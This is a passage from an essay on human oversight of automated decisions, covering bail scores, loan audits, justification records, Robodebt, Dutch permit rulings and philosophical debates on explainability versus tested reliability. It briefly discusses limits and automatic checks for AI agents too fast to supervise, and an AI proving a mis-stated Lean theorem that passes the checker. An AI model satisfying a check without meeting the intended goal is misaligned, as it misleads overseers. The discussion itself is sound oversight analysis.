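The recommendation still influenced Kentucky's judges. They could already see risk levels before June 2011, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30 to 40 percent. This is probably because the recommendation shields judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation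 can point to the legislature that made it. Agreeing with a system thus gives people a reason for their decision, and usually nobody asks them to justify it further.

Overrides can be unfair, which is a good reason to make people justify them. In slides on the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. But judges could give "flight risk" as the reason for every one of those overrides without revealing the pattern. To find it, someone has to compare override rates between the groups, which also requires records of the cases where judges followed the recommendation.

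### What goes unseen when only some decisions carry reasons

The officer in the earlier example reviewed 1,000 decisions without explanations, overruled the model 85 times and agreed with it 915 times. An auditor who read every written reason would see only the 85 overruled decisions, which include 40 errors that the officer corrected and 45 correct decisions that the officer wrongly overturned. The 60 errors that the officer missed are all among the 915 files without a reason. Nothing in those files shows whether the officer checked a decision or accepted it without checking.

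Mistakes in an applicant's favour are especially easy to miss. Suppose an applicant with a debt ratio of 45 percent and 40 months in the job has missed two payments, but a clerk enters none. The model returns a default probability of 0.114 instead of 0.343, and the bank lends. The applicant gets no letter listing the facts that counted and has no reason to ask for one. A refused applicant whose letter lists a missed payment that never happened will probably complain. If the bank learns about mistakes mainly from complaints, it will conclude that its records make people look riskier than they are, even if the opposite mistake is just as common.

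The bank eventually learns which of its borrowers default. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders and judges can see their mistakes only after lenient decisions, when a borrower doesn't repay or a defendant doesn't come to court. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Nobody can find out whether White would have come to court if he had been released.

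The invented bank therefore can't compare reasons with results for the same decisions. It has reasons for its refusals but never learns how those loans would have turned out, and it has no reasons for most of the loans it approves. It could start by recording reasons for a sample of approvals. If loans to people with a new job and "strong prospects" default twice as often as others with the same score, the bank would learn that this is a poor reason to lend.

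Approvals also matter to people who are refused. A refusal letter may correctly cite a bank's rule against lending to anyone whose default probability is above 0.20, while officers quietly make exceptions for customers they know. The refused applicant can discover this only if someone compares the refusal with approvals of similar applicants.

### Why an explained score does not justify a decision

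Suppose the bank gains g euros on a repaid loan and loses l euros on a default. If the probability of default is p, the average result of lending is

(1 − p)g − pl

Lending pays if this is above zero, which is the case when

p < g / (g + l)

With a gain of 500 euros and a loss of 2,000, the threshold is 500 / 2,500, or 0.20. For the applicant who scored 0.206, the bank can expect an average gain of 397 euros from repayment and an average loss of 412 from default, so it refuses. If a default costs only 1,500 euros, the same applicant gets the loan:

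| Loss on a default | Threshold | Average result of lending at 0.206 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 0.20 | −15 euros | Refuse |
| 1,500 euros | 0.25 | +88 euros | Lend |

The applicant, the model and the score are the same in both rows, so the attributions are too. The cost of a default is not an input, so none of the score is attributed to it. A counterfactual explanation uses the threshold but doesn't show why that threshold was chosen.

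This refusal depends on a precise estimate of the loss on a default. With a gain of 500 euros, lending to the applicant becomes worthwhile once that loss falls below about 1,930 euros. If the bank has overestimated its losses by 4 percent, perhaps because it now recovers more money from people who default, it should have lent under its own rule. An officer would not find this mistake by studying the applicant's debt, payments and job.

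The formula also assumes that the bank should maximise its average profit. If the bank also counted the refusal of a good borrower as a harm worth 100 euros, the threshold would rise to 600 / 2,600, or 0.23, and the applicant would get the loan. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower the threshold again. These are choices about whose interests matter, and the bank can't settle them with data on past loans.

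Kentucky's legislature made such a choice when it recommended lenient bail for everyone with fewer than 14 points. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched how often judges were already releasing people without money bail. The checklist ranked defendants in the same order with either cut-off. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail. That goal may well justify the higher cut-off, but it would not appear in any explanation of a defendant's score.

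A decision can also be easy to explain and still rest on a false assumption. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent recipients debt notices. It often assumed that a person had earned their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The calculation was easy to follow, but it gave no good reason to think that the person had been overpaid. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review, and that their targets rewarded the number of notices issued over accuracy.

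### What a justification record contains

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue in *Beyond Explainability* (2021) that explanations are useful but not enough to make a high-stakes system legitimate. In related work that uses credit decisions as an example, they say a justification needs an independent norm that defines a good result, and evidence that the decision meets it. They also want people to be able to challenge decisions on the same terms, so a refused applicant could dispute either the bank's norm or the evidence that the refusal meets it.

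Their two requirements are a good start for a written record, but the bank also needs to list its assumptions. Evidence from old loans supports a new decision only if the new case is similar enough and the costs have not changed. For the invented bank, a record could look like this:

| Part | What the bank writes down | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Lend when the average result for the bank is above zero | A new law or policy that gives weight to other interests |
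| Evidence | Of 400 past borrowers with scores from 0.18 to 0.22, 80 defaulted | A default rate in this range that moves well away from 20 percent |
| Data | Debt ratios come from documents less than three months old | A new data supplier or older documents |
| Population | Applicants have jobs and at least a year of payment records | An applicant who is self-employed or has just arrived from abroad |
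| Costs | The bank gains 500 euros on a repaid loan and loses 2,000 on a default | A change in either figure that moves the threshold |

Organisations are most likely to neglect the last column, but it makes the record useful to an overseer. An officer can't recheck the whole model for every applicant, but can notice that an applicant is self-employed and so falls outside the bank's evidence. An analyst can watch the average loss on defaults and warn the committee when it falls below 1,930 euros.

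The bank also has to show how strong its evidence is. A default rate of 20 percent among 400 borrowers has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 24 percent, so the bank can't conclude that borrowers like the refused applicant default more than 20 percent of the time. It still has to set a cutoff somewhere, and mistakes near the cutoff cost it little. It estimates that lending to this applicant would lose it 15 euros on average. But a wrong refusal may harm the applicant far more, so a bank that took this into account might send all applications scoring from 0.18 to 0.22 to an officer. It could also lend to some randomly chosen applicants just above 0.20 to find out how many repay. If its analysts have found an equally accurate formula that would approve the applicant, the record should include their reason for keeping the original.

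A bank that wants its officers to weigh anything besides profit should put it in writing, because officers may otherwise apply a norm of their own. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in lending and human resources, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system, either a version meant to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

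Developers already have templates for parts of such a record. *Datasheets for Datasets* covers the data used to develop a model, and *Model Cards* cover a model's intended use, its test data and how well it performed. Adkins and colleagues propose *Method Cards*, which give engineers instructions for using a method. Their template has entries for choosing a threshold, inappropriate uses, known weaknesses, and ways to detect when the data have changed. A developer can fill in most of these for a loan model. But the developer can't know what a default costs a particular bank or whose interests that bank should count, so the organisation that uses the model has to add those parts.

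As the EDPS summarises it, Johann Laux's proposal would require organisations to produce detailed reports justifying their use of an automated system, including why they need it, what it is for and what results they expect. They would also have to publish tests of how well their human oversight works. Laux starts from the idea that institutions earn trust by planning for error and self-interest, including that of the overseers.

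### The Dutch ruling on nitrogen permits

In the Netherlands, a dispute about approvals led the highest administrative court to require authorities to disclose their assumptions. Nitrogen from livestock farms damages protected heaths and bogs. From 2015 a national programme, the PAS, let provinces permit new sources of nitrogen on the expectation that total pollution would fall. Software called AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen a project would add to each protected area. Farmers who received permits had no reason to question the calculation, but environmental groups went to court.

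*Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019), an article on automated decisions in Dutch environmental law, describes the Council of State's ruling of 17 May 2017 on partly automated decisions. The court found a risk that nobody outside the government could follow or check these decisions, because people lacked insight into the choices, data and assumptions behind them. This could put one side at a disadvantage in court and make it harder for judges to review a permit. The authorities therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. According to Benhadi, the ruling confirmed a recent line of Dutch cases.

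The duty covers favourable decisions, which is unusual among the rules on automated decisions. The applicant got the permit, but it also affected other people and protected natural areas. The duty also requires more than an explanation of how inputs lead to an output. Specialists could explain the figures from AERIUS because it is a physical model of how pollution spreads, but the environmental groups also needed to know why the government expected nitrogen to fall and how much room it thought this would leave for new farms.

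In May 2019 the same court held that the PAS could not support permits, because the expected reductions it relied on were not certain when the authorities granted the permits. A correct AERIUS calculation was therefore not enough to justify a permit.

The ruling concerns public authorities, and a private bank would resist publishing its profit on each loan because competitors could read it. The bank could give the figures to its regulator instead. The applicant would then depend on an official, but someone outside the bank could at least ask where the figure of 2,000 euros came from.

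### Boilerplate, hindsight and sampled audits

Officers who must write a reason for every decision may soon write the same one every time. Kentucky courts' use of "flight risk" is an example. The state legislature, which seems to have noticed the problem, considered a 2015 bill that would require courts to give reasons "specific to the defendant" when denying release on certain drug charges. Specific wording is a weak safeguard now that a language model can write a fluent paragraph about any applicant in seconds. A better test is whether the reason distinguishes the case from those decided the other way. "High debt" fails this test as a reason for refusing a loan if the bank lends to many people with the same debt ratio, unless the officer can point to another difference.

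Documentation of whole systems can go stale in the same way. Adkins and colleagues note that practitioners sometimes find general system descriptions time-consuming to write and see no clear incentive to write them. A justification record is more likely to stay current if it has consequences, for example if the bank must stop automatic refusals when an assumption listed in the record fails.

Another objection is that people often decide first and look for reasons afterwards. This would invalidate an explanation, which has to describe what actually produced the decision. It is less damaging to a justification, because a refusal can be right under the bank's policy whatever first prompted the officer to make it. But someone who looks for reasons afterwards can usually find them for either answer. For the refused applicant, an officer could justify a refusal by citing a high debt ratio, or a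 loan by citing more than three years in the same job. Officers have much less freedom to choose reasons this way if the bank fixes the norm and threshold beforehand.

Even a sound reason can hide an unlawful motive. If an officer refuses an applicant because of their ethnicity but cites the debt policy, the refusal may fit the policy, but the officer has still discriminated. In such a case, a justification can't replace an account of what drove the decision. Comparing how the officer treated similar applicants, as Albright did with judges, is more likely to expose the motive than reading the officer's reasons one by one.

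Because of these problems, it may be better to write one careful justification for a whole class of decisions and then audit a sample of them. If a useful reason takes three minutes to write, writing one for each of the 915 decisions in which the officer agreed with the model would take almost 46 hours, more than the officer's working week. An auditor who spent 20 minutes on each of 50 files would need about 17 hours and could check the original documents. Since 60 of the 915 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one wrong decision about 97 percent of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise the error, which is easier for a miscopied payment than for a bad prediction.

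Sampling works less well for problems that affect few people. Suppose five of the errors concern applicants whose payment records are from abroad. A random sample of 50 would miss all five about three times in four. The EDPS also warns that audits come after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never get a correction. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups. It describes a form of double-checking in which two people judge the same case without knowing each other's answer. An auditor who works this way is less likely to repeat the officer's mistake.

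The bank could combine the two approaches by asking for an individual reason whenever a case falls outside the standing justification, whether or not the officer agrees with the model. An officer who accepts a score of 0.12 for a self-employed applicant would have to write down why the score is reliable, because the bank's evidence covers only employees. An officer who overrules the model would still give a reason. In the many ordinary cases where the standing justification applies and the officer accepts the score, the officer would confirm that the assumptions hold, and the auditor would check some of those confirmations against the documents.

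## Whether explanation is the right aim for oversight

An auditor can find a miscopied payment by comparing a file with the original document, without knowing how the model uses payments. Some philosophers apply the same idea to whole systems, arguing that people may use a system nobody can explain if tests show it is reliable enough. Others reply that overseers need explanations to catch a system's mistakes, or that institutions owe explanations to the people they decide about, however good the decisions are.

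### Relying on a system that passes its tests

The argument from reliability is short:

1. People may rely on a result if it comes from a process that is reliable for cases of that kind.
2. Tests can show that a process is reliable even if nobody can explain its results.
3. Therefore people may rely on a well-tested system without an explanation.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this that they call computational reliabilism. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right because the system gets doses right most of the time. Developers can support that claim by comparing the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data, and by checking that a result does not depend on a poor simplification in the model. The record of earlier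 systems and the judgement of experts also count, so reliability means more than a high score on one test.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools can do better than testing. A doctor who trusts a skin cancer model because a second program shows which features mattered also needs a reason to trust that program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against untested attributions, but it does not apply to readable models, or to counterfactual explanations, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it again.

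A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much testing can establish. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on about 106,000 women whom researchers assigned at random to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 percent. False alarms did not increase. At these rates, screening 1,000 women who have cancer would find 67 more of the cancers. Because chance decided which kind of screening each woman got, the AI-supported procedure very probably caused the improvement, and nobody had to explain any of the system's scores to establish this. (The software did mark suspicious areas on some images. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much the marks contributed.)

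A woman whose screening finds nothing can learn that the procedure misses about one cancer in five, but this average may not apply to her. Suppose the procedure found 85 percent of cancers in most women but only 60 percent in a group that accounts for 18 percent of the cancers. The average would still be 80.5 percent. A woman in that group needs the lower figure, and she would get it from a breakdown of the trial's results, not from an explanation of her own score.

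Detecting more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, which would suggest a real benefit, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models matters when it threatens their ability to generalise, or the quality of the decisions that clinicians and machines make together. A model may generalise poorly to a hospital in another country, which may have different scanners, patients or radiologists. For example, a model might learn to recognise the scanner at a hospital that treats the sickest patients, and so do well in tests there and badly elsewhere. An explanation might reveal this before another hospital adopted the model. Testing the model at the second hospital would be more conclusive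 but slow, because if six women in 1,000 have cancer, the hospital has to screen almost 17,000 women to see 100 cancers.

A model that is reliable in one place can also become unreliable there over time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep sending people from that area for unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to notice because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like one whom surgery has saved. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

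Even a reliable output does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Doctors who trust the prediction can still disagree about which risk to take. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects.

A system's treatment recommendation may already depend on a choice between values. Véliz and colleagues point out that a patient can't tell whether a black box recommended chemotherapy because it prioritises a longer life over less pain. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the system rank several suitable treatments, with information about their risks, so that doctor and patient can choose. That solves much of the problem without explaining how the black box works, although the ranking may still favour one set of values.

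### What a demand for explanation can cost

The philosopher Alex John London argues that demanding explanations can harm patients. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his reasoning. Medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. A less accurate system misses more diseases and leads to more unnecessary tests. London concludes that doctors, who have a duty to prevent harm, should put accuracy first wherever they know little about the underlying causes.

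Doctors used aspirin long before they understood it, so one could argue that people can use algorithms they don't understand. Véliz and colleagues reply that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. People also decide how an algorithm works, so they have more power to make it understandable.

The pneumonia project, in which a readable rule exposed the misleading asthma pattern, looks like a counterexample to London's argument. A defender of testing can reply that the pattern correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that a hospital should test a model on the decision it will be used to make, which here was who should get that care. But someone still has to notice that predicting deaths under the usual care is different from deciding who should get it.

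London also assumes that explanations reduce accuracy. Rudin disputes this for tables of meaningful facts, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between the two. Fazelpour (2024) adds in *Disciplining deliberation* that a trade-off between two measurements does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. A bank's readable model might be one percentage point less accurate on old loans and still lead to better lending, if it helps officers find enough copying mistakes.

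Some of London's critics have answered the charge that preferring readable systems is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer readable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this preference seriously. The preference matters in practice because an accurate system does no good if nobody follows it. Suppose doctors are right 80 percent of the time on their own. If they follow a 92 percent accurate black box in half their cases, they will be right 86 percent of the time. If they follow a 90 percent accurate readable model in nine cases out of ten, they will be right 89 percent of the time. But this favors the readable model only while the preference lasts, and training might change it.

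Maya Krishnan considers three reasons for wanting explanations, which Buijsman also summarises. One is that decision-makers want a justification for believing an output. Krishnan answers, much as Durán and Jongsma do, that reliability provides one. Another is that people want to prevent discrimination. Krishnan thinks comparing outcomes between groups and correcting the model is enough for this. The bank could take borrowers who repaid old loans and compare how often its model rejects those from each group. It would need many cases and a record of each borrower's group, and it still couldn't show that bias caused a particular refusal.

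Finally, people want to know how to combine their own judgement with the model's output when the two disagree. Krishnan suggests that they only need to know which facts the model used. Buijsman finds this unlikely, because showing people how important each input was has done little to improve their decisions in experiments. But a list of inputs differs from a ranking of their importance. A loan officer who knows the model's three inputs can see that the applicant's new job is not among them, which is a good reason to depart from the score.

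### Robbins's catch

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Robbins would ask a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, refusing a loan needs an explanation, but flagging a suspicious card payment doesn't, because the customer can confirm the payment.

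Robbins thinks accuracy is enough for decisions that need no explanation. One example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins says it can't cause harm, since a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses would have been no better off without it. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. They could then miss cases they would have caught without the program.

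Robbins also includes software that classifies skin moles, because a doctor who orders a biopsy doesn't have to explain what made the mole look malignant. This reasoning leaves out the risk of telling a patient with cancer that the mole is harmless. Robbins notes that one such system performed poorly on dark skin. Doctors could find that fault by testing the software on patients with dark skin, but probably not by reading explanations of individual results.

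For decisions that do need an explanation, Robbins sees a catch in using a learned model:

1. An explanation is useful only if a person can tell whether the decision rested on acceptable considerations.
2. To tell, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can write those considerations into ordinary rules.
4. Therefore a learned model whose explanations are useful is unnecessary.

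The weak step in the argument is from knowing the considerations to writing the rules, because people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much weight to give each. The invented bank knows that debt and missed payments are acceptable grounds for refusing a loan, but it has to train a model on data to learn that a missed payment should add 0.7 to the log-odds and a point of debt 0.03. People can also recognise an unacceptable ground, such as an applicant's height, without a complete list of acceptable ones.

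Robbins is more convincing about decisions made on unfamiliar grounds. If a diagnosis depends partly on the exact colour of a patient's eyes, the doctor can't use that explanation to judge whether to accept the diagnosis. Researchers could investigate the connection, which may be valuable but doesn't help the doctor with that patient.

### Why outcomes may still favour explanations

Buijsman first accepts that outcomes are what matter, and argues that they often favour explanations anyway:

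1. An institution should choose the procedure that leads to the best final decisions.
2. When people check a system's outputs, the final decisions depend on how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones.
3. People do this badly when they see only an output and an accuracy figure.
4. Good explanations would help them do it better, and would help developers correct the system.
5. Therefore an institution whose staff check outputs has a reason to require explanations.

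There is good evidence that people are bad at checking automated decisions. In a study that Buijsman describes, recruiters did worse and put in less effort with a system that was 85 percent accurate than with one that was 75 percent accurate. It is less clear whether explanations help. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation have made little or no difference in many experiments, but points out that they also failed to help people predict what the system would do. If participants understood the system no better than before, the experiments couldn't show what real understanding would achieve.

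That is a reasonable reading of the experiments, but it makes the claim about good explanations hard to test, because whenever an explanation fails to help, a supporter can say it wasn't a good one. A bank also has to choose among the tools that exist now. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends those tools, arguing that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions.

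Explanations might also help developers correct a system after it has failed, though developers don't always need them. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess that the moon's shape and colour caused the error. For subtler faults, developers may need to find the cause inside the network. Buijsman cites research at Anthropic that isolates parts of a network responsible for certain outputs, but grants that changing those parts can have unintended effects.

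Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to reject it for a less accurate system that people can explain. The mammography trial seems to be such a case, since it measured what radiologists detected with the AI's help, not how accurate the AI was alone. Buijsman's argument is stronger against a bank that has tested only its model and assumes that its officers will use it well.

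Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems jobs in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the systems. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting the patient's risk. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis. John Zerilli and colleagues describe an insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee decides the rest without seeing any AI output, so a person can explain every rejection.

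The hypothetical bank could copy the insurer by approving clear cases automatically and letting officers decide the rest without seeing a score. Officers would then not be tempted to copy the model, but if they predict default less well than it does, the bank will make worse decisions in the difficult cases. The bank also still couldn't explain why some applicants had to wait for an officer while others got their loans at once. An approval can harm people other than the recipient, as the Dutch nitrogen permits showed, so Buijsman's view that approved claims need no contestation is true only for the person who gets the money.

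### Self-advocacy and the right to object

Other philosophers hold that people are entitled to explanations even if average outcomes don't improve. Buijsman summarises an argument by Kate Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy:

1. People have a right to pursue their goals within the institutions that make decisions about them, and to object to mistakes and unfairness.
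2. They can't do this without knowing which rules an institution applies and how it has applied them.
3. Therefore institutions owe them explanations.

For the refused loan applicant, self-advocacy could mean deciding whether to pay off some debt before applying again, or noticing that the missed payment in the file belongs to someone else. Buijsman groups this argument with related ones by Bram Vaassen and Seth Lazar. Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar argues that people who hold power over others through AI are legitimate only if they can explain its use, even when they use it for the common good.

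*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that these arguments require explanations that are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. That difficulty may apply to a full account of a large network's reasoning, but the applicant in the example needs only the facts the bank used, the threshold and a change that would have reversed the decision. A bank can provide all of these for any model it can run.

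Another reply is that institutions should explain the system as a whole. They could publish its goals, error rates and biases, and how well people oversee it. Buijsman, who developed one such proposal, says that it lets people object to the system but doesn't give them the reasoning behind the decision about them. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk instead criticizes counterfactual explanations, which she says promise to empower individuals but leave them dependent on the officials and experts who provide them. She argues for information about how a system distributes benefits and burdens, in a form that the public can understand and debate. Citizens need this information to ask whether a bank's lending rule is fair, even though an individual explanation can help an applicant get a loan.

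*All you need is…. justification* argues that people who want to contest a decision are better served by understanding why it is correct, if it is, than by knowing how the system works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, similarly distinguish the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that support the decision. Knowing the supporting reasons helps an applicant who wants to dispute the policy, but is less useful to one who suspects discrimination.

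Vredenburgh argues that the person affected by a decision has a claim to an explanation from the institution. That doesn't by itself show that a loan officer needs the same explanation to oversee the model's decisions. The officer may need the model's error rates, which may be of no use to the applicant.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

People can't fully explain their own decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues, in an argument that Durán and Jongsma endorse, reject the assumption that AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers. They also deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. A doctor explains a diagnosis by citing symptoms and test results, not by describing what happened in their brain, and may not know what really prompted it.

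Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes a similar point about science. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen worried that nobody can guarantee an opaque model used all the relevant features of its data and no others. Peters replies that nobody can guarantee this for human scientists either, since irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously. Other scientists can still have good reasons to trust their classifications.

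Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend a double standard for certain situations and apply their arguments to automated transport. There are at least two good reasons to treat machines differently. First, a machine's flaws can affect more cases. If one of a bank's 50 loan officers has an odd prejudice, about 2 percent of the files are affected, but if the bank's only model has the same prejudice, all of them are. Second, people know roughly what mistakes to expect from each other, such as a tired driver's errors, but a machine can make mistakes they would hardly expect from a person, such as braking for the moon.

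In another respect, machines are easier to examine than people. The bank can remove the missed payment from a file, run the model again and see what changes, but an officer can't forget the file and decide afresh. A stricter standard for machines could therefore demand more testing instead of more explanation.

### Checking the output itself

An overseer who can dependably check a system's answer doesn't need to know how the system found it. In mathematics, for example, a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms by the permitted rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A mathematician can therefore know that the theorem is true without being able to follow the proof or knowing how the AI system found it.

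Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a theorem uses this subtraction by mistake, an AI system can prove it correctly without proving the intended result. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, even if nobody reads the proof.

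In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. An overseer who wants to know whether a theorem is true can still rely on a proof checker's kernel, but a mathematician who wants to use the idea behind the proof on another problem has to understand it. A bank that moves its model to a new country has a similar need for understanding, because it must judge which old patterns will still hold there.

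Few decisions can be checked as reliably as a formal proof. A biopsy can check a mole that software classifies as malignant, but doctors don't normally remove moles it classifies as harmless, so biopsies reveal its false alarms but usually not the cancers it misses. A loan officer can check the applicant's documents and the arithmetic, but no current test can show whether the applicant will repay.

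When nobody can check an answer directly, a second, independent judgement can help. Buijsman describes another Swedish screening study, by Dembrower and colleagues, in which one radiologist and an AI system examined each woman's images separately, and a woman went on to further assessment if either flagged a possible cancer. Because the two judgements were independent, a negative result from one couldn't lead the other to drop a warning, though a cancer that both missed would still go undetected.

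Sterz and colleagues describe a way for software to select the cases a person should see. In conformal prediction, a system gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. To aim for 90 percent, developers take past cases with known diagnoses, note the probability the model gave to each correct diagnosis, and find the threshold that 90 percent of these probabilities reach. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that reaches that threshold. If the list has one entry, the system decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues report that limiting people's choices to these lists made their decisions more accurate on some tasks. But the 90 percent rate is an average over patients like those in the past cases, and it may not hold for a new population.

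### Contestation, monitoring and institutional review

People who contest a decision can supply information that the institution lacks. An applicant can point out that a missed payment was someone else's, or that a better-paid job starts next month. But contestation misses mistakes in people's favour, and mistakes that people can't recognise or lack the time or confidence to dispute. If 40 of 100 wrongly refused applicants realise that something is wrong and half of those object, the bank hears about only 20 of the mistakes.

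Contesting a decision depends partly on explanation. To spot a missed payment recorded in error, the applicant has to know that the bank counted it. Buijsman argues that people who accept the facts but dispute the reasoning have no good alternative to an explanation. Henin and Le Métayer have proposed an alternative in which people suggest a different decision rule and the institution tests it against its own. For example, an applicant might suggest ignoring a single missed payment that is more than two years old, and the bank could test this rule on past loans. Buijsman objects that with an opaque system it is hard to say how the two rules differ and why one is better. The bank could still find out which rule makes fewer mistakes overall, but not necessarily what went wrong in the applicant's case.

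A simpler remedy is to have a second officer decide the application again from the original documents, without trying to reconstruct the model's reasoning. The applicant then gets a decision that a person can explain, provided the officer is allowed to depart from the score.

Monitoring the results of many decisions can reveal that defaults are rising or that the model refuses more good borrowers from one group than another. It is less reliable for small groups. If 50 borrowers each have a 20 percent chance of default, the bank expects 10 defaults, but chance alone would produce 14 or more about 11 percent of the time. With 500 borrowers, 140 defaults instead of the expected 100 would almost certainly mean that something had changed. Monitoring also misses outcomes that nobody observes, such as whether refused applicants would have repaid.

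Users can add to official monitoring of a system. Langer and colleagues include a talk by Motahhare Eslami on users of online platforms who investigate and document failures themselves, often finding harms that formal audits miss. Eslami's team worked with users and industry staff to design WeAudit, a platform that helps people do this together. User reports are good for finding problems but poor for estimating how common they are, because the people who report are not a random sample.

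In an institutional review, reviewers consider whether an organisation should use the system for this purpose at all, and who answers for it. They need the system's aims, the evidence for them, the consequences of each kind of mistake and the available alternatives. They can find an unjustified threshold, a model the bank never tested for its current use, or overseers with no real power. According to Sterz and colleagues, critics of present policies want institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight. However, reviewers can approve a sound system without noticing that a clerk copied the wrong payment into one file. The review also depends on reviewers independent enough to reject a system their organisation has already paid for.

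### When systems decide faster than people can read

Suppose a system makes ten decisions a second, and a person needs ten seconds to read each one. Keeping up would take 100 people reading at all times. Adding explanations would increase that number, since each decision would take longer to read.

Whether a person can stop a decision depends on how soon it takes effect. Baum and Laux point out that a person who reviews a batch of decisions before their release can still stop each one, even if the system produced them hours earlier. A bank that computes refusals in seconds could hold the letters until the next morning and let an officer examine the unusual ones, but a car's emergency brake has to act immediately.

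For systems like that, Baum and Laux describe anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before the system acts and revise them after seeing how it behaves. Engineers might adjust how close an obstacle must be before the car brakes. A bank might let software approve loans of up to 5,000 euros each and no more than 200,000 euros a day. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly and on too large a scale for people to correct each action. The limits fail when they allow a harmful action that the people who set them did not foresee. The bank's software could approve 40 bad loans of 5,000 euros a day without breaking either rule.

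Automatic checks also keep working when decisions are made quickly. A proof checker needs no human reader, and other software can stop a system when its results drift too far from what people expect. If that software takes five minutes to react, though, a system making ten decisions a second will have made 3,000 more. Contestation can then correct some of them, but only if their effects are still reversible, and it may overwhelm staff if thousands of people object at once.

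Explanation is still important in this setting, because investigators who have stopped a system need to find out what went wrong before they restart it. They can spend days on one failure, which no overseer could do while the system was running. The table shows which aim best serves each oversight task and what an explanation can add.

| Oversight task | Aim that serves it best | What an explanation adds |
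|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a system works well enough to use | Tests of the final decisions, in the place of use | May reveal a pattern that will fail elsewhere |
| Checking an answer that has a dependable test | Checking the output itself | May show where to look |
| Judging a case that has no such test | An independent judgement, with information the system lacks | Can show what the system left out |
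| Answering a person's objection | Contestation, with a fresh decision | Tells the person which facts and rules to dispute |
| Finding drift or unequal treatment | Monitoring of results across many cases | May help find the cause |
| Deciding whether the purpose and threshold are right | Institutional review | Little, because these choices need a justification |
| Controlling a system too fast to follow | Limits set in advance, automatic checks and a way to stop it | Little while the system is running |
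| Finding the cause of a known failure | A faithful explanation, tested by changing the system | This is its main use |
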